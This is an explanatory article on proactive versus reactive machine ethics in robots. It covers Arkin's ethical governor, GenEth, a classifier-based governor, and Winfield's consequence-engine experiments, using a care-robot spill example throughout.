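# Proactive and reactive machine ethics: whether robots should anticipate ethical problems or only check proposed actions

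## What proactive and reactive mean in robot ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how to build computers and robots that take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do. It overlaps with safety engineering but covers more, because a robot working in someone's home can intrude on privacy or override a person's wishes without injuring anybody. Researchers have built only a few robots with a component dedicated to moral reasoning. In some, this component only judges actions that another part of the software proposes. In others, it predicts what is about to happen and can make the robot act for a moral reason alone. Writers usually call the first kind reactive and the second proactive, although they disagree about what the two words cover.

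For example, a care robot may be fetching a cup from the kitchen while a person walks towards a puddle on the hall floor. The robot's route crosses neither the puddle nor the person's path. If the robot only checks its own actions, it compares "fetch the cup" with its rules, finds no violation and carries on, and the person may slip. The check has worked as designed, but it covers only the effects of fetching the cup, and the fall would not be one of them.

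### Where an ethical layer sits

Robot controllers vary widely, but most fit a model with three levels. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, illustrate it with the example of getting a beer from the fridge. The top level sets this goal, the middle level breaks it into tasks such as moving to the fridge and opening the door, and the bottom level turns each task into motor actions such as driving forward or raising an arm. For the care robot, the goal is to bring the cup. The tasks are to go to the counter, grasp the cup and return, and the motor actions are turning the wheels and moving the gripper.

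An ethical layer is the part of a robot's controller that evaluates what the other parts propose. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an early one, the ethical governor, which allows or suppresses a proposed action. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) presents a version for robot arms. Bremner and colleagues place their layer between the tasks and the motor actions, where it receives the tasks that the controller suggests and passes on the most acceptable one. The layer's position depends on the code of ethics. A rule about harm to people, for example, is hard to apply to a goal like "bring the cup", which leaves the route open, or to a single turn of a wheel. Keeping the layer separate lets engineers verify it without verifying the whole robot.

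Most work of this sort aims to build what the philosopher James Moor calls an explicit ethical agent. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) starts with ethical impact agents, which merely have effects that matter morally, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safeguards built into their design, such as a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out. Explicit ethical agents have general principles, apply them to varied situations and can reasonably resolve conflicts between them. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and normal adult humans are the prime example. Winfield's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* adds that the steps between these categories are very unequal. Roboticists are only beginning the large step from implicit to explicit agents, and a huge gulf separates explicit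 agents from full ones.

Moor's scale describes how a machine represents ethics, but not when it uses that representation. A robot with excellent principles could still apply them only when another part of its controller proposes an action.

### Two definitions, and Asimov's clause on inaction

In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) survey the explicit ethical systems built by then and call a system reactive if its purpose is to veto or rank the plans that an underlying system suggests. A proactive system can also suggest separate courses of action. By this definition, a layer that ranks plans is as reactive as one that can only veto them, because the plans come from elsewhere in both cases. Most of the systems they surveyed were reactive.

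Shim and Arkin later designed a governor for patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers miss cues they would normally read in a face, and their relationship can suffer. The governor monitors their conversation for signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and responds with a remark or a gesture. It does nothing if nothing goes wrong, and it does not receive a stream of proposed actions to veto.

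Bremner and colleagues define proactive reasoning as reasoning that is "able to initiate action where inaction risks violating ethical principles". They draw on the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories. The First Law forbids a robot to hurt people, and also forbids it to stand by while they get hurt. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Bremner and colleagues use the laws as a familiar code for testing and do not defend them as a workable ethics for real machines.

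When the care robot fetches the cup, it satisfies the first half of the First Law but breaks the second half, the inaction clause, if it could have reached the person in time. Adding this clause to an ordinary check would not be enough to protect the person. A layer that had the clause in its rules and could foresee the fall would block fetching the cup. When the layer blocks a proposal, the robot falls back on its null response, which is usually to stop or to carry on with an earlier task. Stopping does nothing for a person who is about to slip. The clause is useful only if the robot has a better option, such as calling out or moving into the way, and some part of the controller has to supply that option.

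Dennis and Fisher's definition depends only on where a course of action comes from. Bremner and colleagues' definition also requires a forecast, because a robot cannot tell that inaction risks a violation unless it can estimate what will happen if it does nothing. Moor doubts that anyone would want the First Law's clause about inaction applied thoroughly. He points out that the law might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, or lead a robot assistant to interfere with its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk.

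### Three questions inside one word

Outside ethics, robotics researchers use "proactive" even more freely. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* (Buyukgoz, Grosinger and colleagues, 2022) observes that the field lacks a clear definition of the term for artificial agents. It defines a proactive robot as one that acts on its own initiative, in an anticipatory way and without an explicit goal. *The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (2026), a systematic review of proactive robots in human groups, instead counts a robot as proactive if it takes charge, anticipates, or offers help without waiting for a command. Peng and colleagues had already separated anticipating from initiating action, in a scheme that *Does It Affect You?* (2022) adopts. For robot ethics, it helps to go further and ask who originates the option, how far ahead the robot looks, and whether it may act unprompted.

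Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, centre their account of household assistance on who originates the option. They distinguish three levels by what the robot knows. A reactive robot knows both the user's goal and how the user will act. In collaborative assistance, the robot knows the goal but has to infer how the user will pursue it, and in unprompted assistance it has no stated goal. A reactive robot may predict a long way ahead, but it is still reactive because it already has the goal. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, likewise judge initiative relative to the user's instruction. A timer that a user has set goes off without a further prompt, but it makes no proactive decision because the user fixed the trigger and the action beforehand.

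The same question arises inside an ethical robot. If the care robot's task level lists "stand between the person and the puddle", the ethical layer only has to select it. If the list contains only ways to fetch the cup, the ethical layer must generate the alternative itself. The boundary can be unclear. Dennis and Fisher describe one robot whose ordinary controller supplied a short list that already included the rescuing moves, and they infer that the controller was implicitly using ethical considerations. The ethical layer in such a robot looks purely reactive on a diagram, even though producing the list already involved some ethical judgment.

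A robot can predict what a person will do and prepare for it without trying to change it. Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu (2024), in *Anticipation and Proactivity*, had 24 volunteers carry an object towards a robot from about five metres away, past obstacles that left at least four routes. In the reactive condition, the robot moved towards the current position of the volunteer's hand. In the anticipatory condition, it moved towards where a trajectory predictor placed the hand 2.5 seconds later. In the proactive condition, it used the same predictor, but if the volunteer had set off on a needlessly long route, it tried to change their course by pointing out a shorter one and asking which they preferred. Volunteers' ratings of how far the robot was merely reacting differed between all three conditions, though only just between the reactive and anticipatory ones (p = 0.048). They showed no clear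 preference between anticipation and proactivity. The sample was small and the robot's suggestions affected only a few metres of walking, so the study is evidence that people notice the difference, but not that they would welcome a robot's moral interventions.

An anticipatory care robot might predict that the person will cross the hall and plan a detour to keep the cup steady, without using the prediction for any ethical purpose.

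Initiative without look-ahead is possible too, and a method that Buyukgoz and colleagues employ makes the contrast exact. It gives every state *s* a desirability Des(*s*) between 0 and 1. The benefit Bnf of an action α is the desirability of the worst state that could follow from it. Among the method's seven types of opportunity for acting, the simplest concerns only the present:

Opp₀(α, *s*) = min(1 − Des(*s*), Bnf(α, *s*))

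The action is an opportunity to the extent that things are bad now and the action would make them good. Another type looks *k* steps ahead, at the states *s′* that could arise if the robot did nothing:

Opp₅(α, *s*, *k*) = min(max over *s′* of (1 − Des(*s′*)), Bnf(α, *s*, *k*))

Here Bnf(α, *s*, *k*) is the desirability of the worst state that could hold *k* steps after acting now. In an invented example, the present state, with the person still upright, has desirability 0.9, and the worst state three steps later, with the person on the floor, has 0.1. Moving into the way guarantees at least 0.8 both now and later. The first formula gives min(0.1, 0.8) = 0.1 and the second gives min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8. A robot that assessed only the present would have almost no reason to move until the person had fallen. Buyukgoz and colleagues note that their approach does not take ethics into account. The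 designer sets the desirability values, and the formulas work the same way whether those values reflect a person's safety or the cleanliness of the dishes.

Most ethical robots that look ahead have predicted only the near future. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) contrasts its focus on the whole course of a system's behaviour with earlier designs that assess individual actions or short plans. A short forecast may well be enough for a spill a few metres away.

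**Whether the robot may act unprompted.** A robot can foresee the fall and think of a remedy but still lack permission to carry it out. Tang and colleagues give a service agent four modes: staying silent, asking, assisting with information that the user is free to reject, and acting on the world. They also keep a record of what the user has authorised. The agent may not fill in this record by guessing from the user's behaviour. In the hall, asking would be "Have you seen the water?", assisting would be a warning, and acting would be rolling into the person's path. The choice of mode matters because the robot may be wrong about what the person knows. They may be on their way to mop up the water. Dennis and Fisher make a similar point about a resident who smokes at home. A support robot might confirm that the resident understands the risks and from then on leave them alone. Whether a robot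 should intervene without a request is a moral question, which we can't answer by describing its controller.

A *reactive check* is ethical reasoning that begins only when another part of the robot's controller has proposed an action, and then allows, blocks or ranks that action. *Look-ahead* means predicting what will follow from an action, or from doing nothing, before choosing. *Ethical initiative* means starting an action for an ethical reason when no other part of the controller has proposed it. *Proactive machine ethics* covers reasoning with look-ahead, ethical initiative or both, so a description of a robot as proactive should specify which it uses.

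Four simple designs give different combinations of answers when applied to the spill. The consequence engine in the second row is a simulation inside the robot. It predicts how each candidate action, or option the robot is comparing at a given moment, would affect the robot and people nearby.

| Design | Who originates the option? | How far ahead does it look? | May it act unprompted? | In the spill case |
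|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check (ethical governor) | Other parts of the controller | The proposed action and its direct effects | No, it only allows or suppresses | The robot fetches the cup |
| Consequence engine | Other parts of the controller | A short simulation that includes people nearby | Yes, if a suitable option is on the list | The robot intervenes only if the controller listed a way to do so |
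| Monitor of present cues (Shim and Arkin) | The ethical component | No further than the present | Yes, with a remark or gesture | The robot responds once something has visibly gone wrong |
| Ethical layer with a planner (Bremner and colleagues) | The controller first, then the ethical layer if every proposal fails | A short simulation that includes people nearby | Yes | The robot moves to intercept the person |

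The consequence engine is proactive because it predicts the results of actions, but it is still a reactive check as long as it ranks options that other parts of the controller supply. Much of the disagreement over which robots count as proactive comes from designs like this one.

### Reactive control and proactive researchers

Roboticists also use "reactive" in a sense unrelated to ethics. Reactive control links sensing directly to action without planning, as when a robot's wheels reverse because its bumper has touched a chair leg. The biographical note to Arkin, Ulam and Wagner's *Moral decision making in autonomous systems* (2012) lists "behavior-based reactive control" among Arkin's research interests. A reactive ethical check need not be reactive in this sense. Arkin's governor, as Dennis and Fisher describe it, gathers evidence about the situation in logical form and reasons through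 prohibitions and obligations before it reaches a verdict. Reactive control can also start a movement, which a reactive check cannot do because it only assesses proposed actions.

"Proactive" can also describe people. In *How to make ethical robots*, a report on the same paper by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, Zyga (2012) wrote that the researchers stressed "the importance of being proactive rather than reactive in this area". She meant that researchers should take up the ethics of robots before machines that fight wars or look after the elderly become common, and Arkin told her that people needed to start thinking and talking about the issues. This advice has no bearing on how a controller should work. Developers could follow it for years before a care robot goes on sale and still give the robot only a reactive check. The first technique Zyga describes, the ethical governor, is a check of this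 kind.

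## Checking each proposed action against rules

Arkin's group developed the ethical governor for armed military robots, with funding from the US Army Research Office. Its logic does not depend on weapons, and Arkin and colleagues expected the design to suit domestic and healthcare robots too. They named it after the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine's performance within set bounds. The ethical governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's behaviour and the motors that carry it out. It examines only one class of action and lets all others through unchecked. In the military version, that class is the use of lethal force. A care robot's designers might instead choose entering a bedroom, handing over medicine and touching a person.

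### From proposal to verdict

The robot's behavioural controller sends each proposed action to the governor, which has two parts. The first, evidential reasoning, turns sensor data, the proposed action and background information about the mission into logical statements. For a care robot, these might be DestinationIsBedroom, ResidentAskedForPrivacy and MedicineDue. The governor recomputes the statements for each new proposed action. The second part, constraint application, fetches the active rules from memory and tests them against the statements.

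Each rule is a short record that states whether it is a prohibition or an obligation, where it comes from, whether it is active and what it means in plain language. The record ends with a logical formula. In a care home, a prohibition from the home's privacy policy could have the formula "ResidentAskedForPrivacy AND DestinationIsBedroom".

The governor tests prohibitions first. If any prohibition's formula is true, it suppresses the proposal. If they are all false, it moves on to the obligations and looks for at least one that is true. With *F* for the active prohibitions, *O* for the active obligations and *E* for the evidence about a proposed response ρ, the test is:

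permit(ρ) if and only if every *f* in *F* is false given *E*, and at least one *o* in *O* is true given *E*

If ρ fails, the governor replaces it with the null response, ø, or an acceptable alternative. In the published algorithm, the null response is for the robot to hold back and continue its mission. In some tasks, a null response that stops the robot abruptly can itself be dangerous.

Suppose a care robot needs permission to enter a bedroom. It has the privacy prohibition above and one obligation, which applies when a resident's medicine is due.

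| What the controller proposes | Has the resident asked for privacy? | Is medicine due? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the bedroom with the medicine | Yes | Yes | Blocked by the prohibition |
| Enter the bedroom with the medicine | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Enter the bedroom to vacuum | No | No | Blocked, because no obligation applies |
| Nothing | No | Yes | The medicine stays in the cupboard |

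The vacuuming case shows how strict the test is. No rule forbids the robot to enter, but the test also requires an obligation to enter, and the robot has none. This default is sensible for lethal force, but it would be a nuisance on a care robot because the designers would have to write an obligation for every legitimate errand.

In the last case, "obligation" has a narrower meaning than usual. The governor's obligation to deliver medicine only permits a delivery that the controller has already proposed, whereas a nurse with the same obligation would have to start the delivery herself. If the controller never proposes a delivery, the formula can be true without having any effect.

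If a proposed action passes both tests, the governor then checks whether it is proportionate. It looks for the way of carrying out the action that achieves the purpose with the least harm to bystanders, and suppresses the action if even that way would do too much harm for what it achieves. A care robot could compare several routes to the bedside and choose a slow one that keeps clear of the resident's oxygen tube. This check requires some prediction, but only of the direct effects of the action that the controller proposed.

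When the governor intervenes, it also notifies the robot's planning software, which can then replan, and warns the human operator about the rules at stake. After the privacy block, the planner might propose leaving the medicine with a nurse, and the robot would do that instead. But the governor requests a new plan only after blocking an action, so this can't help when the controller has proposed nothing objectionable.

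Arkin and colleagues tested a prototype of the governor in MissionLab, a simulation environment for autonomous robots. As Dennis and Fisher point out, the test scenarios supplied the governor with the information it needed. The design assumes that a robot can accurately identify what it is looking at, which Arkin and colleagues admit robots could not yet do in most situations. The tests therefore show that the governor's logic runs as intended, but give little evidence of how it would handle uncertain information.

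The choice of logic may not carry over to care either. Ordinary predicate logic was enough for the military version because the laws of war are fairly clear about what they require and forbid. Arkin and colleagues thought that deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, would suit healthcare better. Arkin told the robotics site Robohub that he believed the framework could work for service robots. His group had built a version for healthcare but had not yet looked at service robotics in the traditional sense.

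### A governor that watches people

The healthcare version keeps the two halves of the governor but applies them to a conversation between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) replaced the military constraints with if-then rules and added a "response output" field to each rule's record, which triggers an action when the rule fires. This gives the governor ethical initiative, because a true formula now makes the robot speak or gesture, whereas in the military version it can only block a proposed action or help to permit it.

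The rules describe how people should behave. They prohibit yelling, foul language, interrupting and withdrawn silence, and require staying until the end of the session and keeping everyone safe. To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average loudness over the first few minutes, then checks whether their voice stays more than a set margin above that average for longer than a set time. Remarks such as "uh-huh" don't count as interruptions. A pressure sensor in the seat detects whether the patient has left, with a delay so that a shift in posture doesn't count. For safety, the robot compares the situation with a list of risks drawn partly from the patient's medical history.

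If several rules apply at once, the robot follows an order of priority set by an expert. It picks a remark and a gesture at random from a short list for each type of problem, and it drops any response that has already failed. It might tell an angry patient, "Let's calm down now." In an unsafe situation, it asks both people to stop what they are doing.

A specialist in occupational therapy for Parkinson's disease reviewed the rules and asked that safety come before everything else, that the patient's diagnosis be given more weight, and that the robot's remarks not blame patients. The worry about blame also applies to the rules themselves. Shim and Arkin want to protect the dignity of both patient and caregiver, but the rules on yelling, swearing, interrupting and silence apply only to the patient. A caregiver who shouts breaks none of them, so the robot would respond only if the safety rule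 covered the situation. If a patient walks out, the robot asks the patient to come back, even though leaving may be a considered decision.

Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, also describes a companion component, the ethical adaptor. The adaptor responds with body language when it detects a gap between the patient's shame and the caregiver's empathy, and the governor handles more extreme situations. To evaluate the governor, the researchers put it on a humanoid robot, filmed simulated interventions and interviewed people aged 60 or over about whether the robot's responses were appropriate. Such interviews can show whether an intervention looks reasonable to an older viewer, but not whether it would improve a real relationship between a patient and a caregiver.

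### Ranking a fixed menu of actions

GenEth compares possible actions with one another, using a principle that a program has learned from ethicists' judgments. In Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, an action is a list of whole numbers, one for each duty. A positive number means that the action satisfies the duty and a negative number that it violates it. To compare actions *a*₁ and *a*₂, the program subtracts the second action's score from the first's on every duty *i*, which gives the difference Δ*dᵢ*. The principle consists of one or more clauses, each of which sets a minimum *v* for every difference:

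*p*(*a*₁, *a*₂) is true if (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,₁ and … and Δ*dₙ* ≥ *vₙ*,₁) or … or (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,ₘ and … and Δ*dₙ* ≥ *vₙ*,ₘ)

When *p* is true, *a*₁ is ethically preferable to *a*₂. At the start, the minimums are so low that every action counts as preferable to every other. The program raises them until the principle no longer produces any ranking that the ethicists rejected. If this also excludes a ranking they accepted, the program adds another clause to cover it.

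Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a car that can take over from its driver. In one case, the driver is weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores 2 points better on staying in lane and 2 points worse on respecting the driver's autonomy, and it is the ethically preferable action. In another, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object. Taking control is again 2 points worse on autonomy but has no advantage, so the car should leave the driver alone. From these two cases, the program learns that an action is preferable if Δlane ≥ 1, or if Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1.

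A principle learned this way can go badly wrong on a case that its examples didn't cover. By the fourth case, GenEth has a principle with three clauses. In the paper's sixth case, a person is in the road and the driver has not begun to brake. Taking control is 2 points better on preventing imminent harm and 2 points worse on autonomy. None of the three clauses favours taking control, and one favours leaving the driver in charge. Entering the ethicists' verdict on the sixth case would correct the mistake. Anderson and Anderson call the principle's judgments on untested cases provisional, and this example supports that description.

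Bremner and colleagues say that GenEth could make only reactive ethical decisions because it had no simulator. But Anderson and Anderson describe a system that "decides its next action by using a principle", which makes ethics the source of everything the robot does.

The Andersons' medicine robot partly supports this description. *Robot Be Good*, their own account in Scientific American, describes how they programmed a principle of this kind into Nao, a small humanoid robot. A supervisor, typically a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to occur, and similar figures for the benefit. The robot weighs its duties to prevent harm, promote the patient's welfare and respect the patient's autonomy. It recalculates them as time passes and reminds the patient once reminding ranks above not reminding. It emails the supervisor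 only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

The robot has ethical initiative because no other part of the controller has to propose the reminder. It also has a kind of forecast, though the doctor supplied it in advance. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) extended the approach to simulated and real robots. Dennis and Fisher report that a simulated version repeatedly chose among six actions, including recharging, reminding a patient and notifying a supervisor. The Andersons also imagine a more complete robot, EthEl, which would make rounds of a care home and then return to its charger as its duties required.

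As Bremner and colleagues point out, GenEth does not itself predict what people are about to do. But "reactive" is a misleading term for a robot whose principle can prompt it to act. The more serious restriction is that the robot can choose only from a fixed set of actions. Even if that set included a warning about the puddle, the robot would need duty scores that reflect the approaching fall, and someone or something would have to provide them.

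### A trained classifier in place of written rules

The robot-arm governor in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, from March 2026, follows the basic pattern of checking a proposal and stopping it if necessary. Its only input is a written description of the task, from which DistilBERT, a small language model, estimates the probability that the task is ethically unsafe. The researchers trained the model on part of ETHICS, a dataset of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. Guardrails that screen language models' inputs and outputs often work similarly.

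The governor turns the model's two output probabilities, **p**, into a risk score:

*R* = 0.6 *p*(unsafe) + 0.2 (1 − max **p**) + 0.2 Var(**p**)

The first term measures predicted harm, the second the model's uncertainty, and the third how far apart the two probabilities are. If *R* is below a threshold τ, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise, it moves to a safe pose. This threshold is the only rule in the published algorithm, although the paper presents the method as combining machine learning and symbolic reasoning. The paper gives no value for τ.

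The governor could stop exactly the same tasks without the uncertainty and variance terms, by using a threshold on *q*, the probability of "unsafe". There are only two outputs, so the other has probability 1 − *q*, and all three terms depend on *q* alone. *R* always rises as *q* rises, so any threshold on *R* is equivalent to some threshold on *q*.

The classifier correctly identified 1,173 acceptable texts and 866 unacceptable ones. It wrongly flagged 324 acceptable texts and missed 419 unacceptable ones, about a third of those it should have stopped. Its overall accuracy was about 73%. The paper calls these texts task instances, although the only labelled data it describes comes from ETHICS, which is not a collection of robot tasks.

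The training curves show that the model overfitted, learning its examples too closely to handle new ones well. Its error on the training texts fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05, while its error on texts held back from training rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75. The researchers acknowledge the problem but describe the behaviour as consistent with a conservative safety filter. A conservative filter should err on the side of false alarms, but this one had fewer false alarms than missed unacceptable texts.

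Risk scores clustered near 0.10–0.15 and 0.65–0.70, which the researchers interpret as a separation between routine and hazardous tasks. Those values are near the ends of the formula's range, so the clusters mainly show that the classifier was confident. Its confidence is poor evidence of risk because about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

The tests on robot tasks used simulated descriptions rather than a physical arm. The paper claims real-time operation but doesn't report response times or the number of scenarios tested. Even a much better classifier would be limited by its input, because "Move the cup to the table" reads the same whether or not a child's hand is in the way. The researchers plan to add cameras and sensors that detect how close people are.

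### Why keep the check separate?

Engineers can add a separate check to an existing robot. Arkin and colleagues call the governor "a bolt-on component". Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, designed their ethical layer around a general model of robot controllers so that it could work with many of them. The layer is also much smaller than the full controller, so it is easier to examine. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, even formally verified a governor that removes some of a robot's options.

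Explicit rules also make it possible to explain a decision. When Arkin's governor blocks an action, the operator can look up the rule, its origin and a plain-language description. With GenEth, an engineer can trace a choice to a clause of the principle, and from there to the cases that produced it. The robot-arm governor lacks most of this advantage, because an operator can learn from a score of 0.67 that the classifier flagged an action, but not why.

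Proving that a separate ethical layer reasons correctly does not guarantee that its information is correct. If it relies on the same cameras as the rest of the robot, it will miss the same people. Dennis and Fisher found that the systems they surveyed either used very simple methods to gather evidence or had someone supply it in a convenient form.

The main failure of a pure check is that it does nothing when every proposed action is harmless, as in the spill case. One remedy is to make the controller propose every possible task, including those unrelated to its goal. In an earlier experiment, researchers did this by dividing the floor into a grid and treating each square as a possible destination. Bremner and colleagues doubt that this would be practical in most settings, and rewriting the controller would also lose the advantage of a layer that engineers can test on its own.

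## Simulating consequences before choosing an action

A consequence engine, a simulation inside the robot, can catch some dangers that a rule check misses, because it simulates inaction as one of the robot's options. If a person falls into a hole while the simulated robot stands still, standing still gets a bad score. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) described such an engine in *Towards an Ethical Robot* and tried it on small wheeled robots.

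### From sensing to choice

A tracking component supplies the engine with the current positions and headings of the robot and the people around it, and the engine copies them into a simulator. For each candidate action in turn, the engine runs the simulation forward as if the robot had chosen that action and records what happens to everyone. An evaluator scores each outcome for danger, and separate safety and ethical logic uses the scores to choose among the actions. The engine sends its recommendations only after it has tested every action. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which could carry on without it.

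Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
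| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls |

With *r*(*a*) for the danger to the robot and *h*(*a*) for the danger to the person, the rule for choosing an action *a* is:

if *h*(*a*) is the same for every action, choose one with *r*(*a*) = 0; otherwise, choose one with the smallest *h*(*a*)

The person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Because they differ, the second half of the rule applies, and the robot chooses "ahead right", the action with the smallest score. It bumps into the person, although it could have stayed safe by turning left or standing still. The collision is itself a minor harm, so the robot compromises the part of Asimov's First Law against injuring a human to satisfy the part against allowing harm through inaction.

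If all four scores for the person were 10, a robot that could not help would look after itself, because the scores would again be equal. But if the person's scores differ at all, the robot ignores what happens to itself. It would drive into the hole to reduce the person's score from 4 to 3. Dennis and colleagues, who rewrote the engine so that they could verify it, list this among the engine's shortcomings. Their version could not express, for example, that a robot may come "too close" to somebody if that saves the robot from destruction.

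The rule judges actions by their results, which makes it a simple form of consequentialism. Winfield asked the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper whether the robot could count as ethical. She replied that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so the robot takes account of one kind of moral consideration. This is a much weaker claim than saying that it chooses the right action all things considered. The scores are the only ethical part of the design, and with different scores the same simulations could help a robot get in someone's way.

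### Three trials with small robots

For the experiments, Winfield and colleagues used e-pucks, small mobile robots designed for teaching engineering. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres and contained a "hole" 60 centimetres square, which existed only in software. One e-puck had the consequence engine. Another, which stood in for a human, drove straight ahead and turned away from obstacles but could not detect the hole.

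The ethical robot relied on an external motion-tracking system to locate everyone and a laptop to run the simulator, and the researchers programmed the position of the hole in advance. The trials therefore tested prediction and choice but barely tested perception.

The engine started again every half-second, and the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time. Each simulation covered the next ten seconds, in which the proxy human would travel about 0.7 metres. This fixed the number of actions that the engine could consider:

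0.5 s × 600 = 300 s of simulated time, and 300 s ÷ 10 s = 30 actions

The researchers used this budget on a grid of six by five destinations, spread over a square metre around the hole and the robot's goal. To rank thirty destinations, they needed finer scores than 0, 4 and 10. A destination scored higher if it brought the robot closer to its goal. Whenever the simulation showed the proxy in danger, a second, stronger term raised the scores of destinations towards the proxy. According to Dennis and colleagues, the researchers chose the weights so that the sum would reproduce the written rule's priorities.

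In the first trial, the ethical robot was alone, and it steered round the hole on its direct route every time. In the second, the proxy headed for the hole. In a typical run, the ethical robot set off for its goal, detected the danger after about four seconds and intercepted the proxy less than two seconds later. The proxy's obstacle avoidance turned it away, and the ethical robot returned to its own route. The ethical robot rescued the proxy in every run.

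The third trial added a second proxy, and both proxies started facing the hole at the same distance from it. Winfield's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014) reports that the ethical robot rescued one proxy in 16 of the 33 runs, both in three and neither in 14. It saved at least one in 58% of runs, and there was clearly time to save one in the others.

### Why the robot dithered

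Videos of the failures showed the robot starting towards one proxy, detecting the danger to the other almost immediately and turning towards that one instead. By the time it had finished turning back and forth, it could no longer reach either.

The engine kept no memory between its half-second cycles, so it scored the rescues each time without taking into account which one was already under way. Because the proxies were equally far from the hole, the two rescues scored almost the same, and a tiny change in position could reverse their order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going to the first proxy scores 0.81 and going to the second scores 0.80. Half a second later, the scores are 0.80 and 0.82. The robot turns round because of this 0.02 difference, as the score includes no penalty for changing course.

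The successful runs were due to luck. The robots never started at exactly the same positions or times, so the danger to one proxy sometimes appeared a cycle earlier, and the ethical robot had already dealt with it before the second rescue became a serious alternative. In the three double rescues, it saved the first proxy quickly enough to reach the other as well.

Frequent re-evaluation also made the single rescue reliable. The engine assumed that the proxy would continue in a straight line at a constant speed, which real e-pucks don't quite do. Each re-evaluation discarded the accumulated error, and the error shrank as the two robots approached each other. Re-evaluating less often would mean fewer reversals, but the robot would act on a wrong prediction for longer.

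A better remedy is to make the robot persist with a rescue unless an alternative is clearly better. If it is carrying out action *a*, it switches to *b* only if:

score(*b*) > score(*a*) + *m*

With a margin *m* of 0.05, the robot in the example would have kept going to the first proxy. The margin must be small enough for the robot to abandon a rescue that has become unnecessary, for instance because the proxy has turned away by itself.

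Winfield and colleagues could also have programmed a rule for choosing between the proxies, but they decided against it because they thought such a rule should rest on ethics rather than engineering. A margin isn't morally neutral either, since it favours whoever's danger the robot happens to detect first. It may still be acceptable, because without one the robot saved nobody in 14 of the 33 runs.

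### A shorter list on humanoid robots

Vanderelst and Winfield moved the design to two NAO humanoids, one acting as the ethical robot and the other as a proxy human. The arena had two tables as destinations, one of which the researchers designated as dangerous. The proxy human walked at about 3 centimetres per second and the ethical robot at about 8, which made it easier for the ethical robot to intercept the proxy.

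In place of a grid, the controller listed at most five destinations: the two tables and three points along the proxy's predicted path. It guessed the proxy's goal from the table that the proxy was facing most directly, and left out any point that the ethical robot couldn't reach first. The ethical layer simulated each option about once a second. It calculated how safe the proxy would be from *d*, the predicted final distance to the dangerous table in metres:

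safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. If the proxy's safety under an action was 0.75 or less, meaning it would end up within about 36 centimetres of the danger, that figure was the action's whole score. Above 0.75, the score depended on the robot's own safety and, more heavily, on whether it would be obeying an order.

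Four experiments tested the priority of Asimov's laws using the same code. When the robot's default goal was the dangerous table, it went to the safe one instead. When the proxy ordered it to the dangerous table, it obeyed. When the proxy walked towards danger, the robot intercepted it, and had to come closer to the dangerous table than the proxy did. In the last experiment, the robot was ordered to go to the safe table while the proxy was heading for the dangerous one. The robot stopped the proxy first and then carried out the order.

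To prevent needless switching, the ethical layer enforced an option only if it scored at least 0.2 more than the next best. This rule might not stop the robot from dithering between two victims, because it compares the two best options without accounting for which one the robot is already pursuing. Taken literally, it would stop the layer from enforcing either of two equally good rescues.

Vanderelst and Winfield defend the short list partly by citing evidence that people weigh only two or three strategies at a time. A short list also keeps the robot responsive. But the evidence concerns how many options people consider, and deciding which options to include is harder. Choosing three points on a person's predicted path assumes that the robot should rescue people by getting in their way, and all three points become less useful if the prediction is wrong. The grid at least offered moves that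 nobody had selected as rescues, such as approaching from an unexpected side, though neither it nor the short list included calling out. The sampled version gives up the grid's wider coverage, and its controller needs a rough description of a rescue in advance.

### Does the engine count as proactive?

Dennis and colleagues concluded that the engine "pro-actively selects actions" to protect people from harm. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, similarly wrote that the robot "will act proactively" when it anticipates danger and can intervene. In the same year, however, Dennis and Fisher called most ethical systems reactive and thought that a layer that could request options of its own would be the first concrete case of ethical proactivity. Both had co-written the earlier paper on the engine by Dennis and colleagues, so they probably had not changed their minds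 about how it works.

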